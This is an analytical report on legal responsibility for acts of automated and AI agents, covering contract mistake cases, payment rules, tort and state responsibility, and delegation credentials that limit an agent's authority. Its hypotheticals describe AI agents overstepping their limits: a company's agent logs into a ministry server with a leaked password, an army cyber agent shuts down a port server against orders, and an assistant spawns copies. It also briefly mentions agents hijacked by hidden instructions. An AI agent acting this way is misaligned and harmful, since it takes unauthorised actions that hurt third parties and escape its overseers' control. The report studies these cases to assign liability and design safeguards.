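In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make matching changes to a program that fetched prices from other exchanges. The program, which supplied most of the orders on Quoine's exchange, stopped placing them. B2C2's director had anticipated that there might be too few orders for his own program to calculate a price, and had set it to sell one ether for ten bitcoin in that case. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin.

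Quoine's system then wrongly flagged two customers trading with borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's program sold them 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin in 13 trades, at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 knew or should have known it. Four of the five judges disagreed. They found that the buyers were mistaken about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of the trades, and that such a mistake does not make a contract void at common law.

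The judges also held that B2C2 had no guilty knowledge. Neither firm knew about the trades when they happened, so the judges examined what B2C2's programmer knew between writing the code and the sale. He had set the price to keep the program running and to protect the firm if something unexpected happened, and had not planned to exploit a breakdown. He emailed Quoine early the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", but the trades were already complete.

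The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought this approach gave the machines too much power, and wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". His test was what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what had happened. B2C2's own email showed the answer, and he would have let Quoine reverse the trades.

The Court of Appeal is Singapore's highest court, so the majority's view stands there, but it may not extend to modern AI agents. The judges stressed that B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. They could therefore infer what its programmer had in mind from what it did. That inference works badly for a chatbot that may offer a discount on one run and refuse it on the next, and whose owner wrote no rule about 40%.

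Suppose the sofa customer had sent a shopping agent to haggle for her, and it got the sofa for €1. On the majority's approach, the shop would need to show that the people behind the agent designed it to exploit such mistakes, or learned of this one and let it continue. On Mance's approach, the shop would only need to show that any reasonable buyer would have recognised the price as an error. Mance's approach seems better suited to agents whose owners cannot predict what the agents will agree to, but it leaves traders less certain that a very profitable deal will stand.

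### A rule written for unexpected actions

In July 2024, the United Nations trade-law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which covers contracts made by software and was published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The Model Law takes the tool approach. Under article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's acts. Otherwise, an act is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. This attribution does not settle who is liable, and users can still sue the supplier of a faulty system.

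Under Article 8, unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the other side cannot rely on an automated action if that person could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it. The guide says this allows a party to "disavow" the output, but in this report's terms it is repudiation, because it concerns the legal effect of the act.

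A principal has to satisfy both conditions, and the one about its own expectations may be harder to meet. The shop wrote its instruction because it knew that a chatbot might offer discounts. If it also put up a notice, that is further evidence that it foresaw the problem. The table gives the likely results under the three approaches.

| What happened | Agency rules, by analogy | Tool, with the law of mistake | Article 8 |
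|---|---|---|---|
| 40% off, with no notice | The shop must sell | The shop must sell | The shop must sell |
| 40% off, despite a clear notice beside the chat | The shop can refuse | The shop can probably refuse | The shop can refuse only if it could not reasonably have expected the discount |
| A €1 sofa, after the customer told the chatbot to agree to anything | The shop can refuse | The shop can refuse | The shop can refuse only if it could not reasonably have expected the sale |

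A strict reading of article 8 would therefore penalise shops that foresee trouble. The guide records a more generous view from the drafting, under which an outcome is unexpected if the party would have refused the contract, or insisted on fundamentally different terms, had it known about the action from the outset. The article also preserves the ordinary law of mistake, so a shop that fails the test can still argue mistake against the customer who paid €1.

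In *Quoine*, article 8 might have helped the buyers. They could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market rate, and a court could consider what B2C2 ought to have known instead of what its programmer actually knew. But the guide does not settle whether a firm ought to have known something while all its staff were asleep.

The UN General Assembly recommended the Model Law to states in December 2024, but it binds nobody until a legislature enacts it, and article 8 is optional even then. According to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*, a new Commonwealth text is meant to help member countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer model laws. Businesses can also write their own rules. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for the European Law Institute, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the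 Institute had not approved the May 2026 version.

### When is a payment unauthorised?

A buyer who cannot undo a purchase may try to recover the money from the bank. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Suppose its user had given it her debit card details and asked it only to compare prices.

In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers lose through unauthorised electronic transfers from their accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. If the transfer paid for eggs and the consumer ate them, for example, she received a benefit, so the transfer does not count as unauthorised.

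A more important exception applies when a consumer gives someone her card or login. That person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until she tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. The official commentary applies this even when the person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, for example when a relative borrows a card to withdraw $50 and takes $500. If the same rule applies to a shopping agent, its user must pay for purchases she did not allow, unless she had already told the bank that the agent no longer had permission.

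Notice to the bank therefore matters a great deal. Telling the agent to stop, or cancelling its subscription, does not notify the bank. If the cardholder notifies the bank on Monday and the agent spends another $200 on Tuesday, she has a good argument that the second payment was unauthorised. Cancelling the card number is safer still, because it does not depend on the bank recognising which payments came from the agent.

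The exception may not fit an AI agent, because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. If the agent is the consumer's tool, a bank could argue that she started every transfer herself. If the company that runs the agent started the transfer, the rules on lending a card apply fairly naturally. If a criminal hijacked the agent with hidden instructions, the consumer's claim is stronger, because she never gave the criminal access.

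Regulation E protects only consumers, so it would not help the market-research company recover a payment for its licence. For most wire transfers by American businesses, an order counts as the customer's own if the bank checked it in good faith using an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. The main exception applies if the customer can prove that the order did not come, directly or indirectly, from anyone it had trusted with its payments or anyone who got access through the customer. A company that gave its agent the payment codes would find this very hard to prove.

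### Why does lack of authority rarely excuse harm to strangers?

Apparent authority does not matter when an AI agent logs in to a private server without permission. A notice stating that the agent may not enter private servers would not protect the company it acts for either. Such a notice lets people decline to deal with an agent whose powers are limited, but it gives a server's owner no way to decline a break-in.

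An instruction not to cause the harm is also a weak defence. In the English case *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a bus company had ordered its drivers not to obstruct rival buses. One driver did so anyway and overturned a competitor's bus. The company had to pay because the driver was doing the company's business, though in a way it had forbidden. If such an order were a defence, employers could escape liability simply by forbidding harmful conduct.

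Courts might not extend that rule to software, but they can still hold the company responsible for its own carelessness. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries they cause by failing to take ordinary care in managing their property, according to a bill analysis by the California Legislature (2025). The ministry could argue that the company should have restricted the agent's network access or tested how it behaved when it found a password.

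Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has also barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill that added this section became law in October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The ministry would still have to prove its claim. The company could still argue that it did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault, such as the ministry's employee who left a working password in a public code repository.

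Autonomy and foreseeability will be difficult to separate because the evidence for both is much the same. A company can't defend itself by saying that the agent decided to act by itself, but it may have a defence if no reasonable company could have predicted that an agent would do this. That defence is likely to get weaker with every published incident. The law still allows the company to tell the ministry that nobody ordered the login, but the company can't use the agent's autonomy as a reason not to pay.

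The ministry could also have trouble recovering damages in negligence because its server still works. Courts in many countries are much more willing to compensate for damaged property, and are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses, such as the cost of investigating a break-in or the value of a negotiating position that the other side has read.

### The missing intent in computer crime

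Computer-crime statutes generally require a human state of mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires that a person intend to gain access to a program or data and know that the access is unauthorised.

In the ministry's case, it is hard to find anyone who meets these tests. The analyst wanted a table and did not know the server existed. The engineers wanted to sell a research tool. The agent used the password, but it is not a person whom a court can convict. American courts can convict a company based on what its employees intended while working for it, but that does not help a prosecutor when no employee intended the login. Combining what several employees knew would not necessarily show that any of them wanted a break-in.

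The difficulty is smaller if someone had a good idea of what would happen. If the engineers had watched the agent use leaked passwords in tests, a prosecutor could argue that they deliberately avoided learning more. Judges often treat such wilful blindness as knowledge, as the Singapore Court of Appeal did when discussing mistakes in contracts. But knowing that an agent sometimes uses such passwords is not quite the same as intending it to enter this server. If the company leaves the other eleven copies running after the ministry complains, and another logs in, its managers will find it much harder to say they had no idea.

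These laws therefore favour companies that never test their agents, because those companies have less incriminating knowledge. The gap also affects civil claims. The American statute lets some victims sue, but only over conduct that violates it, so the ministry may be unable to sue under it without proving intent.

In an essay cited by Kolt, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as "Risky Agents Without Intentions". They propose holding people who use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, so that courts do not have to look for intention in software. This approach makes good sense for compensation but is less attractive for prison sentences, since few people would want to jail an analyst who only asked an AI for a table.

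### Should companies pay even if they were careful?

Under strict liability, the company would have to pay for the harm its agent did, however careful it had been. Ordinary negligence law leaves some losses with the victim. In the earlier example, better controls reduced the yearly chance of a €1 million break-in from 20% to 5%. A company that buys those controls has taken reasonable care, but its agent still causes €50,000 of expected damage a year. If the agent earns only €30,000 a year in profit, it does more harm than good. The company will keep running it as long as other people bear the losses, but would switch it off under strict liability.

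Strict liability also means the ministry does not have to prove what went wrong inside somebody else's software. This is a serious advantage, because the company holds the logs and a model's behaviour is hard to explain even with them. The traders in *Quoine* had agreed to let programs trade for them and could have negotiated a right to cancel strange results, but the ministry, as a stranger, had no such opportunity.

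The objections are partly about who should pay. A small shop that rents a chatbot cannot retrain the model, and the supplier's contract may prevent the shop from recovering its losses. If the law makes only the shop liable, the company best able to fix the model may have little reason to do so. Strict liability for developers has the opposite problem, because their customers choose which passwords, accounts and servers an agent can reach.

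American courts have also traditionally reserved strict liability for unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives, that carry a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone is careful. An agent that collects trade statistics is neither unusual nor likely to injure anybody. The size of a data loss may also depend mainly on what the victim kept on its server. A company would owe almost nothing if its agent mistakenly opened a folder of holiday photographs, but the same mistake might bankrupt it if the folder held negotiating drafts.

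These objections are stronger against making one party pay for everything than against strict liability. Courts could still reduce the damages if the victim was careless, and divide them between the developer and the company using the agent. For harm to strangers, the case for strict liability seems better than the case against it, provided the law limits the kinds of loss covered.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, a manufacturer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm, so neither our ministry nor the market-research company could use it.

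Under the directive, if a manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must also presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. Some tribunals can already do something similar. When Air Canada produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, the Civil Resolution Tribunal inferred that the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure. A judge may draw the same inference against a company that discards its agent's logs before a trial.

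## Can a state disown what an AI system does?

A state may still be responsible under international law for an act of its AI agent that its government disavows. The main rules are the articles on state responsibility adopted by the International Law Commission (2001), a group of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of them as customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. Under article 2, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. This general test does not depend on whether the government wanted the act.

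Suppose an army uses a cyber agent to defend its networks. The agent's orders let it trace attacks to foreign computers but forbid it to change anything on them. It traces an attack to a server in a neighbouring country and shuts the server down. The attacker was only using the server, which also runs the cranes at a commercial port, so the port closes for two days. The comparison case is the market-research company's login to the trade ministry's server, as the company's home government would see it. Four of the articles matter most.

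| Article | Conduct it covers | The army's agent | The company's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of state organs, such as ministries, courts and armies | The state's act, because the army is an organ | Not the state's act |
| 7 | Acts by organs, or by others with governmental powers, that exceed authority or break instructions | Still the state's act, despite the orders | Relevant only if the company has governmental powers |
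| 8 | Acts by private parties on a state's instructions or under its direction or control | Not needed | The state's act only if the government was behind the login |
| 11 | Acts that a state later adopts as its own | Not needed | The state's act if the government openly takes responsibility for it |

### Why the army's orders are no defence

Article 7 attributes an organ's conduct to the state whatever the army's orders were, as long as the organ acted in its official capacity. Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, give the example of a military cyber officer who uses official equipment to disable another country's power grid without permission. The state is responsible, even if other parts of the government disown the officer. The government in our example may truthfully say that nobody ordered the shutdown, but that doesn't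 let it repudiate the act.

In 1898 Spain defended this rule on the ground that states would otherwise abuse their orders as an excuse, since an outsider usually cannot prove what an official was told. The trade ministry has the same difficulty with the company's letter. Article 7 avoids this problem by making the state responsible whatever the official's orders were. Unlike apparent authority in private law, the rule does not depend on what the victim believed, so it protects even a port that never dealt with the army.

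A state is not responsible for what its officials do in a purely private capacity. If a cyber officer uses a military computer to rob a foreign bank for his own benefit, his government can disown the robbery. An AI agent has no private life or money of its own, so it is hard to see how this exception could cover it. A state may therefore find it harder to disown a faulty agent than a corrupt officer.

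### When is a company's agent the state's problem?

The company's home government does not need to disavow the agent, because it can say that the agent belonged to a private company and that no official was involved. If this is true, the login is not the state's act. The 2026 intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, which also involved a private developer's agent, is closer to this case than to the army's.

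The government would lose this defence if its law had given the company governmental powers, for example to run part of the country's cyber defences. Article 5 attributes the use of such powers to the state, and article 7 extends this to cases where the company disobeyed instructions. But selling trade statistics to clients is ordinary business, so article 5 would not cover it.

Chen and colleagues explain that, under Article 8, when a private party goes beyond a state's instructions, those instructions do not make its conduct attributable to the state. Suppose the government had hired the company to prepare for the trade talks and asked for statistics from public websites only. The government's responsibility could then depend on its contract with the company, whereas the army's orders made no difference. However, if officials were controlling the search as it happened, the government could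 not escape responsibility just because the company ignored one of their instructions.

International courts disagree about how much control over a group makes a state responsible for its acts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support of the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but refused to attribute all the rebels' conduct to it. Under the court's "effective control" test, a state must control the particular operation in which the wrong occurs. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later applied a looser "overall control" test to organised armed groups, which requires only that the state support a group and help plan its activities.

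In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane prefers the looser test for armed groups that use AI, because opaque software makes it very hard to prove that a state directed a particular violation. Chen and colleagues see some merit in using it for cyber operations, but think it is too early to say that the law has changed. The test may not fit loose groups of hackers, and it would fit our company badly too. Even if the government had paid for the company's software and tolerated its break-ins, that alone would not make the login the government's act under article 8.

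This gives governments a reason to use private companies for operations they may later want to disown. Officials can then act like the manager who avoids asking how the agent meets its target. The law allows this risk because a looser rule would also make governments responsible for companies they had only subsidised.

A government can still become responsible afterwards if it adopts the login as its own under article 11. According to Chen and colleagues, it must do so clearly and at the highest level. Approving of the login, or quietly benefiting from the drafts, is not enough. This makes adoption much harder to prove than ratification in private law, where a company can ratify an unauthorised purchase by keeping the goods. The ministry would still have good reason to distrust a government that used the stolen drafts in the trade talks.

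### Did the home government take due care?

Even if the login was not the state's act, the home government may have breached a duty of its own. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (Boutin, 2022) describes the general rule that states must not knowingly let others use their territory to violate the rights of other states. A government that breaks this rule is responsible for its own inaction, not for what the private party did.

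The government probably knew nothing about the first login. But if the ministry reports it the next morning and identifies the data centre it came from, the government then knows that eleven copies of the same agent may still be running there. If the government ignores the report and another copy breaks in a week later, the ministry has a much stronger complaint against the government. If the government promptly tells the company to pause the agent and the company secretly disobeys, the government has probably met its duty, because the law requires only reasonable steps.

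It is less clear whether the government should have regulated AI agents before anything happened. Boutin argues that human-rights law can require states to regulate technology companies, but a foreign ministry's trade records are not an obvious human-rights matter. Governments also disagree about whether the general duty binds them in cyberspace, and in UN negotiations they have described it as a voluntary norm.

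The ministry must also show that the login violated its rights under international law, which does not clearly forbid spying. Secretly copying a negotiating position may be lawful between states even if it is a crime under national law. The home government may therefore have no legal need to disavow the company's login, though it still has a political reason to explain its role before the ministry decides how to respond. The port has a stronger case because the army's agent stopped the port from working.

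### Does AI need its own rule of attribution?

The army's government might object that articles 4 and 7 were written for people. No soldier shut down the port's server, and everyone on duty may have been asleep. Boutin agrees that the law of state responsibility presupposes human conduct, so for the shutdown, someone has to identify the human conduct that led to it.

One solution is to look at the decision to use the agent. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that existing law is sufficient because the commander who decides to deploy a weapon is an organ of the state. She applies this even to a future system that selects and attacks people entirely on its own. Deploying such a system would be wrongful if the commander could not foresee that it would attack only lawful targets.

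Boutin mostly agrees, but is more specific about whose conduct matters. When an operator directly controls a system, the operator's conduct can be attributed to the state. If the system acts alone once activated, the important choices are those of whoever deployed it and set its limits. She also warns about systems that require a person to approve each action but work too fast for that person to judge the recommendation. Responsibility then rests more convincingly on the officials who chose the system than on the operator who approved the action.

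A few scholars cited by Pacholska doubt that a state is responsible for a fully autonomous machine it did not directly and effectively control. Boutin thinks such doubts could become serious if future systems move far beyond human control, because the link to any human choice might be too weak. She suggests treating such a system like a private party under article 8, as acting on the state's instructions or under its control. But she dislikes this solution because it could encourage people to treat software as a moral agent or even a legal person.

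Pacholska proposes treating fully autonomous weapons like organs of the state that deploys them. She thinks it would sometimes be unfair to blame a commander for a system that passed its legal review and then failed in conditions like those of its tests. Her argument draws on an opinion of the International Court of Justice, which broadly defined an agent of the United Nations as any person through whom the organisation acts. The court had people in mind, so she presents her proposal as a possible development in the law. She also says it would not make the weapon legally or morally responsible.

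The choice matters most when the people involved were careful. Suppose the army tested its agent on a thousand simulated attacks, and the agent left foreign computers alone every time. If the wrongful act was the decision to deploy the agent, the government can argue that the decision was reasonable. If the agent's own conduct counts as the army's, the port only needs to show that the shutdown was attributable to the state and broke a rule that does not itself excuse reasonable errors. It does not need to examine the army's tests, which the army would probably refuse to share.

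Boutin treats a causal link between human conduct and the violation as part of attribution, but Pacholska says the general law of state responsibility does not require one. On Pacholska's reading, the government gains little by arguing that the agent's reasoning was too complicated to trace back to its engineers. That argument could matter on Boutin's reading if the system had developed far beyond its original design.

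Current agents do not require a new rule to connect them with the state, because people choose their tasks, give them access and switch them on. For victims like the port, however, the organ approach works better, because it does not make compensation depend on evidence held by the other side. States could reach a similar result by treaty, without deciding whether software is an agent. A treaty on space objects already requires a launching state to pay for damage its object causes on the ground, however careful the state was.

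### Can the government plead an honest mistake?

The government may accept that the shutdown was its act but say that its agent reasonably mistook the port's server for the attacker's. The articles contain no general defence of mistake, so whether a mistake matters depends on the obligation the state is accused of breaking.

In war, for example, armed forces must not target civilians. Pacholska argues that a state does not break this rule if its commander makes an honest and reasonable mistake after taking every feasible precaution. She cites a 2005 decision by a claims commission for Eritrea and Ethiopia, which looked for evidence of deliberate or indiscriminate attacks. She notes, however, that other scholars think even a reasonable mistake breaks the rule. The law is also unsettled when a state uses force in self-defence because it wrongly believes it is under attack.

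AI makes this argument harder to apply, because it is unclear whose belief should count. The agent may have given the port's server a 97% chance of belonging to the attacker, but that is not evidence that any person honestly believed it did, or that 97% was high enough. The army should have asked how often the agent was wrong when it reported such confidence, and what could happen if a wrongly identified server controlled cranes or hospital equipment.

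Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued in March 2026 that courts should ask what harm was objectively foreseeable when a state deployed an AI system. This test is more practical than searching software for intentions. Attackers often use other people's computers, so an army should expect its agent to trace some attacks to innocent owners. The army's order not to change foreign computers suggests that it knew about this danger.

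An army that buys its agent from a company cannot avoid these questions by staying ignorant. Boutin argues that states must test the military AI they acquire and ask suppliers for the information they need. If the supplier won't say how often the agent breaks its limits, a careful army should not give the agent the ability to shut down foreign servers.

### Could it plead force majeure?

Under article 23, a state can plead force majeure only if an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control made it materially impossible to meet its obligations. It is not enough that compliance became difficult. The defence fails if the state's own conduct caused the situation, alone or with other factors, or if the state had assumed the risk of it.

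*Exploring the Application of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict* (Albader, 2023) applies these conditions to autonomous weapons and concludes that the defence should always fail. It cites a 1906 case in which a French warship accidentally killed an American aboard another vessel during firing practice. France had to pay because it had been careless. By contrast, an aircraft in distress that accidentally releases its bombs may qualify for the defence, provided its crew could not have prevented the emergency.

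The government has its best case when a hacker takes over the army's agent, because it can say that an outsider caused the harm and that it could not regain control in time. Albader replies that the army knew hackers might attack its agent and accepted that risk by deploying it. She applies the same reasoning to malfunctions.

Her conclusion seems too broad. If using a machine always meant accepting every known risk of failure, an air force could never plead force majeure for an aircraft in distress, because aircraft are known to fail. Pacholska writes that lawyers usually treat a simple mechanical malfunction of a weapon as force majeure, while an overlooked design fault may make the state responsible.

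Most uninstructed acts by AI agents are probably closer to design faults than to breakdowns such as a worn cable. If an agent shuts down a server because its training rewarded it for stopping attacks, its developers may simply have failed to make it follow the army's limits reliably. The army could also have prevented the shutdown by blocking the agent from sending commands to foreign computers. The defence would then fail even without Albader's broad rule about assumed risk. The most plausible exception is an unusually sophisticated hack that succeeds despite good security.

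Even if the plea succeeds, the state may still have to compensate the port for its material losses, because Article 27 leaves that question open. The plea also creates a political problem. A government that says its agent was beyond its control will struggle to convince the neighbouring country that it can now stop the agent, and may give that country more reason to fear another incident.

### What does the law ask for instead of denial?

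A state that is responsible for an act must deal with the consequences, whether or not anyone ordered it. Under article 30, the state must stop the act if it is continuing and, where circumstances require, offer assurances that it will not happen again. Under article 31, the state must make full reparation. The army would need to let the server restart, and if the port lost €3 million, the government would owe that amount. It might owe less if the port had carelessly left the server open to the original attacker.

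Money cannot repair every injury, so the neighbouring country may also be owed what the International Law Commission calls satisfaction, such as an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology. The demand must be proportionate and must not humiliate the responsible state, which makes it easier for that state to apologise for an accident.

The government could therefore write: "Our agent closed your port. Nobody ordered it to, but we are responsible and will pay." This is more believable than "Nobody ordered it, so we owe nothing," because the government saves no money by denying the order, though it still hopes to avoid retaliation.

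Switching the agent off also adds credibility, because a hostile army that did this would lose its access to the port as well as a defensive tool. Permanently removing the agent's ability to change foreign computers and letting the neighbour check this is stronger evidence than a promise to behave better. Paying €3 million is weaker evidence, since a hostile government might pay it too. An acknowledgement stops the government from later denying that the agent was its own, but it does not prove innocence.

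Governments often prefer to pay without admitting responsibility. Pacholska notes that they do this after both mistaken attacks on civilians and obvious violations, so the payment does not show which occurred. Paying this way may help an embarrassed government compensate victims quickly, but it leaves out an acknowledgement that may matter more to the neighbour than the money.

Making amends also limits how the neighbour may lawfully retaliate. An injured state can take countermeasures, temporarily breaking one of its own obligations in order to make the responsible state meet its duties. For example, the neighbour might suspend a treaty that gives the army's country cheap access to the neighbour's ports. It must first demand that the responsible state comply and, except in urgent cases, announce the measure and offer to negotiate. The measure must be proportionate, must not involve force,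 and must end once the responsible state has complied.

These rules resemble contrite tit for tat. A lawful countermeasure is not a wrong, so the responsible state has no right to retaliate against it. The rules also share that strategy's weakness, because a state that wrongly blames another may sincerely believe its countermeasure is lawful when it is not. Punishing an innocent government therefore has worse consequences for the trade ministry. Unless the home government was behind the login or failed in its own duties, the ministry's country cannot lawfully break a treaty in response. It can still take unfriendly steps that violate no obligation, such as leaving the trade talks.

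The home government can take similar steps to prevent this, even if it owes no reparation. It can tell the company to pause its agents, help the ministry obtain the logs and say that it regrets the break-in. It can do all this without adopting the login as its own act, because expressing regret for a private company's act does not claim that act for the state.

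## How can an agent's authority be limited so that outsiders can see the limit?

The army's orders to its cyber agent and the furniture shop's instruction to its chatbot were both private, so outsiders could not check either agent's limits beforehand.

A private instruction is also poor evidence afterwards. If the shop shows the customer a file containing the instruction "never give a discount", she can't tell whether it was written before or after the sale. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, call such limits one-sided because the service that deals with the agent never learns about them. In their example, a doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary login details. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it like a doctor and gives it a file that includes a specialist's video. The agent makes its diagnosis without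 the video, and the doctor overlooks the standard caveat that it had not used all the information.

An outsider who can read an agent's limits before dealing with it can refuse anything outside them and keep a copy that the principal cannot later rewrite. A notice beside a chat window can show the limits to human customers, but an agent that orders from hundreds of sellers needs a notice that the sellers' software can read and nobody can forge. A delegation credential serves this purpose with a signed digital record of who authorised the agent, for what, and until when. Issuing and checking these credentials is called authenticated delegation.

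### How does authenticated delegation work?

Suppose a school's office manager wants a buying agent to spend up to $500 on science fair supplies at three sellers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, within the next 24 hours.

She first has to identify the school and the agent. She logs in to an identity provider, a service that vouches for its users to other websites, as Google does when someone clicks "Sign in with Google", and registers the agent there. In South and colleagues' design, this creates one identity record for her and another for the agent. The agent's record can include what it is able to do and where it tends to fail.

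An agent's record should identify one particular copy of the agent. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household whose AI assistant offers to speed up the internet. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these agents connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist by then, and nobody will claim the one that approved the connection. The paper uses the term "thin" identity for the link between each AI action and a responsible human.

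Next, the manager signs the delegation credential, which refers to both identity records and sets the limits. Signing uses two linked numbers called keys. The school keeps one secret and publishes the other. Anyone can use the published key to confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the credential and that nobody has changed it since. If the buying agent changed $500 to $900, the signature would no longer match. The credential can also include the agent's own published key, so a thief who copies the credential can't use it without the agent's secret key.

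When the agent places an order, it sends the credential too. The seller's software checks the signature and compares the order with the permitted sellers, the amount and the expiry time. The software also needs a running total of what the agent has spent at other sellers, which isn't in the credential. Without that total, the agent could spend $500 at each of the three sellers, or $1,500 altogether.

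Even a running total can fail when orders arrive together. If Alder and Birch both ask at the same moment whether $300 is available, each may learn that $500 is left, and the school will spend $600. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) describe their own company's system, which avoids this by reserving the money before it authorises an order. Once it had reserved $300 for Alder, Birch would find only $200 left.

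Suppose the buying agent hands the search for printer cartridges to another company's specialist, the cartridge agent. If the buying agent passed on its full authority, the cartridge agent could spend the whole $500. The buying agent should instead pass on a narrower credential, a practice computer scientists call attenuation.

| | Buying agent's credential | Cartridge agent's credential |
|---|---|---|
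| Authority comes from | The school | The school, through the buying agent |
| Total it may spend | $500 | $200 |
| Permitted sellers | Alder, Birch, Cedar | Alder, Birch |
| Valid | Monday 9 a.m. to Tuesday 9 a.m. | Monday 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. |
| May pass authority on | Yes | No |

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes two ways for a buying agent to limit the authority it hands over. The agent can ask a central server to exchange its credential for a narrower one. This keeps control in one place and makes credentials easier to cancel, but each handover has to wait for the server. Alternatively, the agent can use a credential, such as a Macaroon, that lets it add limits without contacting anyone.

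A Macaroon relies on a one-way function, a calculation that is easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Each added limit produces a new signature:

new signature = *F*(old signature, added limit).

The buying agent passes on only the new signature. To remove the $200 limit, the cartridge agent would need the old signature, which it cannot calculate from the new one. It can add further limits but cannot remove existing ones.

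Attenuation limits each credential but not the total spending they allow together. If the buying agent gave $200 credentials to three helpers, each would be narrower than the school's, but together they would allow $600. The running total therefore has to include the helpers' spending. In our example, the buying agent should have $300 left after it gives the cartridge agent a $200 credential.

Finally, the school may need to withdraw the authority. Suppose someone cancels the fair at noon and the manager revokes the buying agent's credential, which should stop the cartridge agent too. A seller that checks every order with the identity provider will find out immediately, but one that checks only the signature will not, because the signature still matches. South calls revocation a "largely unsolved" problem, particularly when agents have passed credentials along without contacting the issuer.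 The damage is limited because the cartridge agent can spend no more than $200 and must stop at 5 p.m. Agents can do a lot in five hours, so South also suggests limiting how many times they can use a credential.

Revocation is more complicated when an agent works for several people. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes a system called VERA that tracks every route by which an agent received authority. If the school library had separately authorised the cartridge agent, cancelling the science fair's credential would leave the library's in force.

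### OAuth tokens and payment mandates

Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets one online service act for a user on another. For example, a traveller can let a calendar app read her itinerary from an airline without giving the app her airline password. The app receives an access token, a digital pass that it sends with each request. The token might let the app read the itinerary but not cancel the flight.

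AI agents often act as though they were the user. South points out that a service's log may then look the same whether the user or her agent acted. If an agent cancels a traveller's flight in this way, the airline's records will show only that she cancelled it, which makes her disavowal hard to believe. South recommends tokens that name both the user and the agent acting for her.

Purchases need finer limits than access to an itinerary. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, sets these limits in signed records called mandates. A user who is present approves the exact basket and price, while one who wants the agent to buy in her absence signs an "open" mandate containing conditions. According to the payments company Eco, these can include the permitted sellers and items, a budget, a range of amounts and a range of dates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol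 Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs a "closed" mandate for that order and submits it with the open one.

Under AP2, the seller receives a checkout mandate for the goods, and the firms that handle the payment receive a payment mandate. Both contain the same digital fingerprint of the seller's signed offer, so the agent can't use permission to pay for shoes to buy a television.

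This separation helps the buyer in two ways. The seller doesn't need to see her budget, and a seller who knows that an agent can spend $200 has a reason to charge $199. The seller and the firm that releases the payment also check the order separately, so if the seller ignores the conditions on the goods, the firm can still refuse an amount that is too high.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary rule-based code to carry out these checks, even if an AI model handles the rest of the conversation. This is sensible because a clever message might persuade a model to make an exception. The specification also recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. But it does not yet cover delegation from one agent to another, so the school couldn't use it for the handover to the cartridge agent. The school would have to sign a separate $200 mandate for that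 agent or use another method.

### What happens to a $900 order?

In this example, the school uses the credentials in the table, and sellers can read them directly. At 11 a.m. the cartridge agent finds a bulk offer and orders 18 cartridges at $50 each, $900 in total.

If the agent sends the $900 order to Alder, which checks credentials, Alder's software compares the amount with the credential's $200 limit and refuses the order. The school owes nothing and has no sale to repudiate. If Alder complains about the attempt, the school can point to the credential and the refusal.

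The cartridge agent may then try to place five orders of $180 each. The school's credential limits total spending to $200, so Alder accepts the first order, which leaves $20, and refuses the second. A credential that limited only the size of each order to $200 would allow all five, and the school would spend $900.

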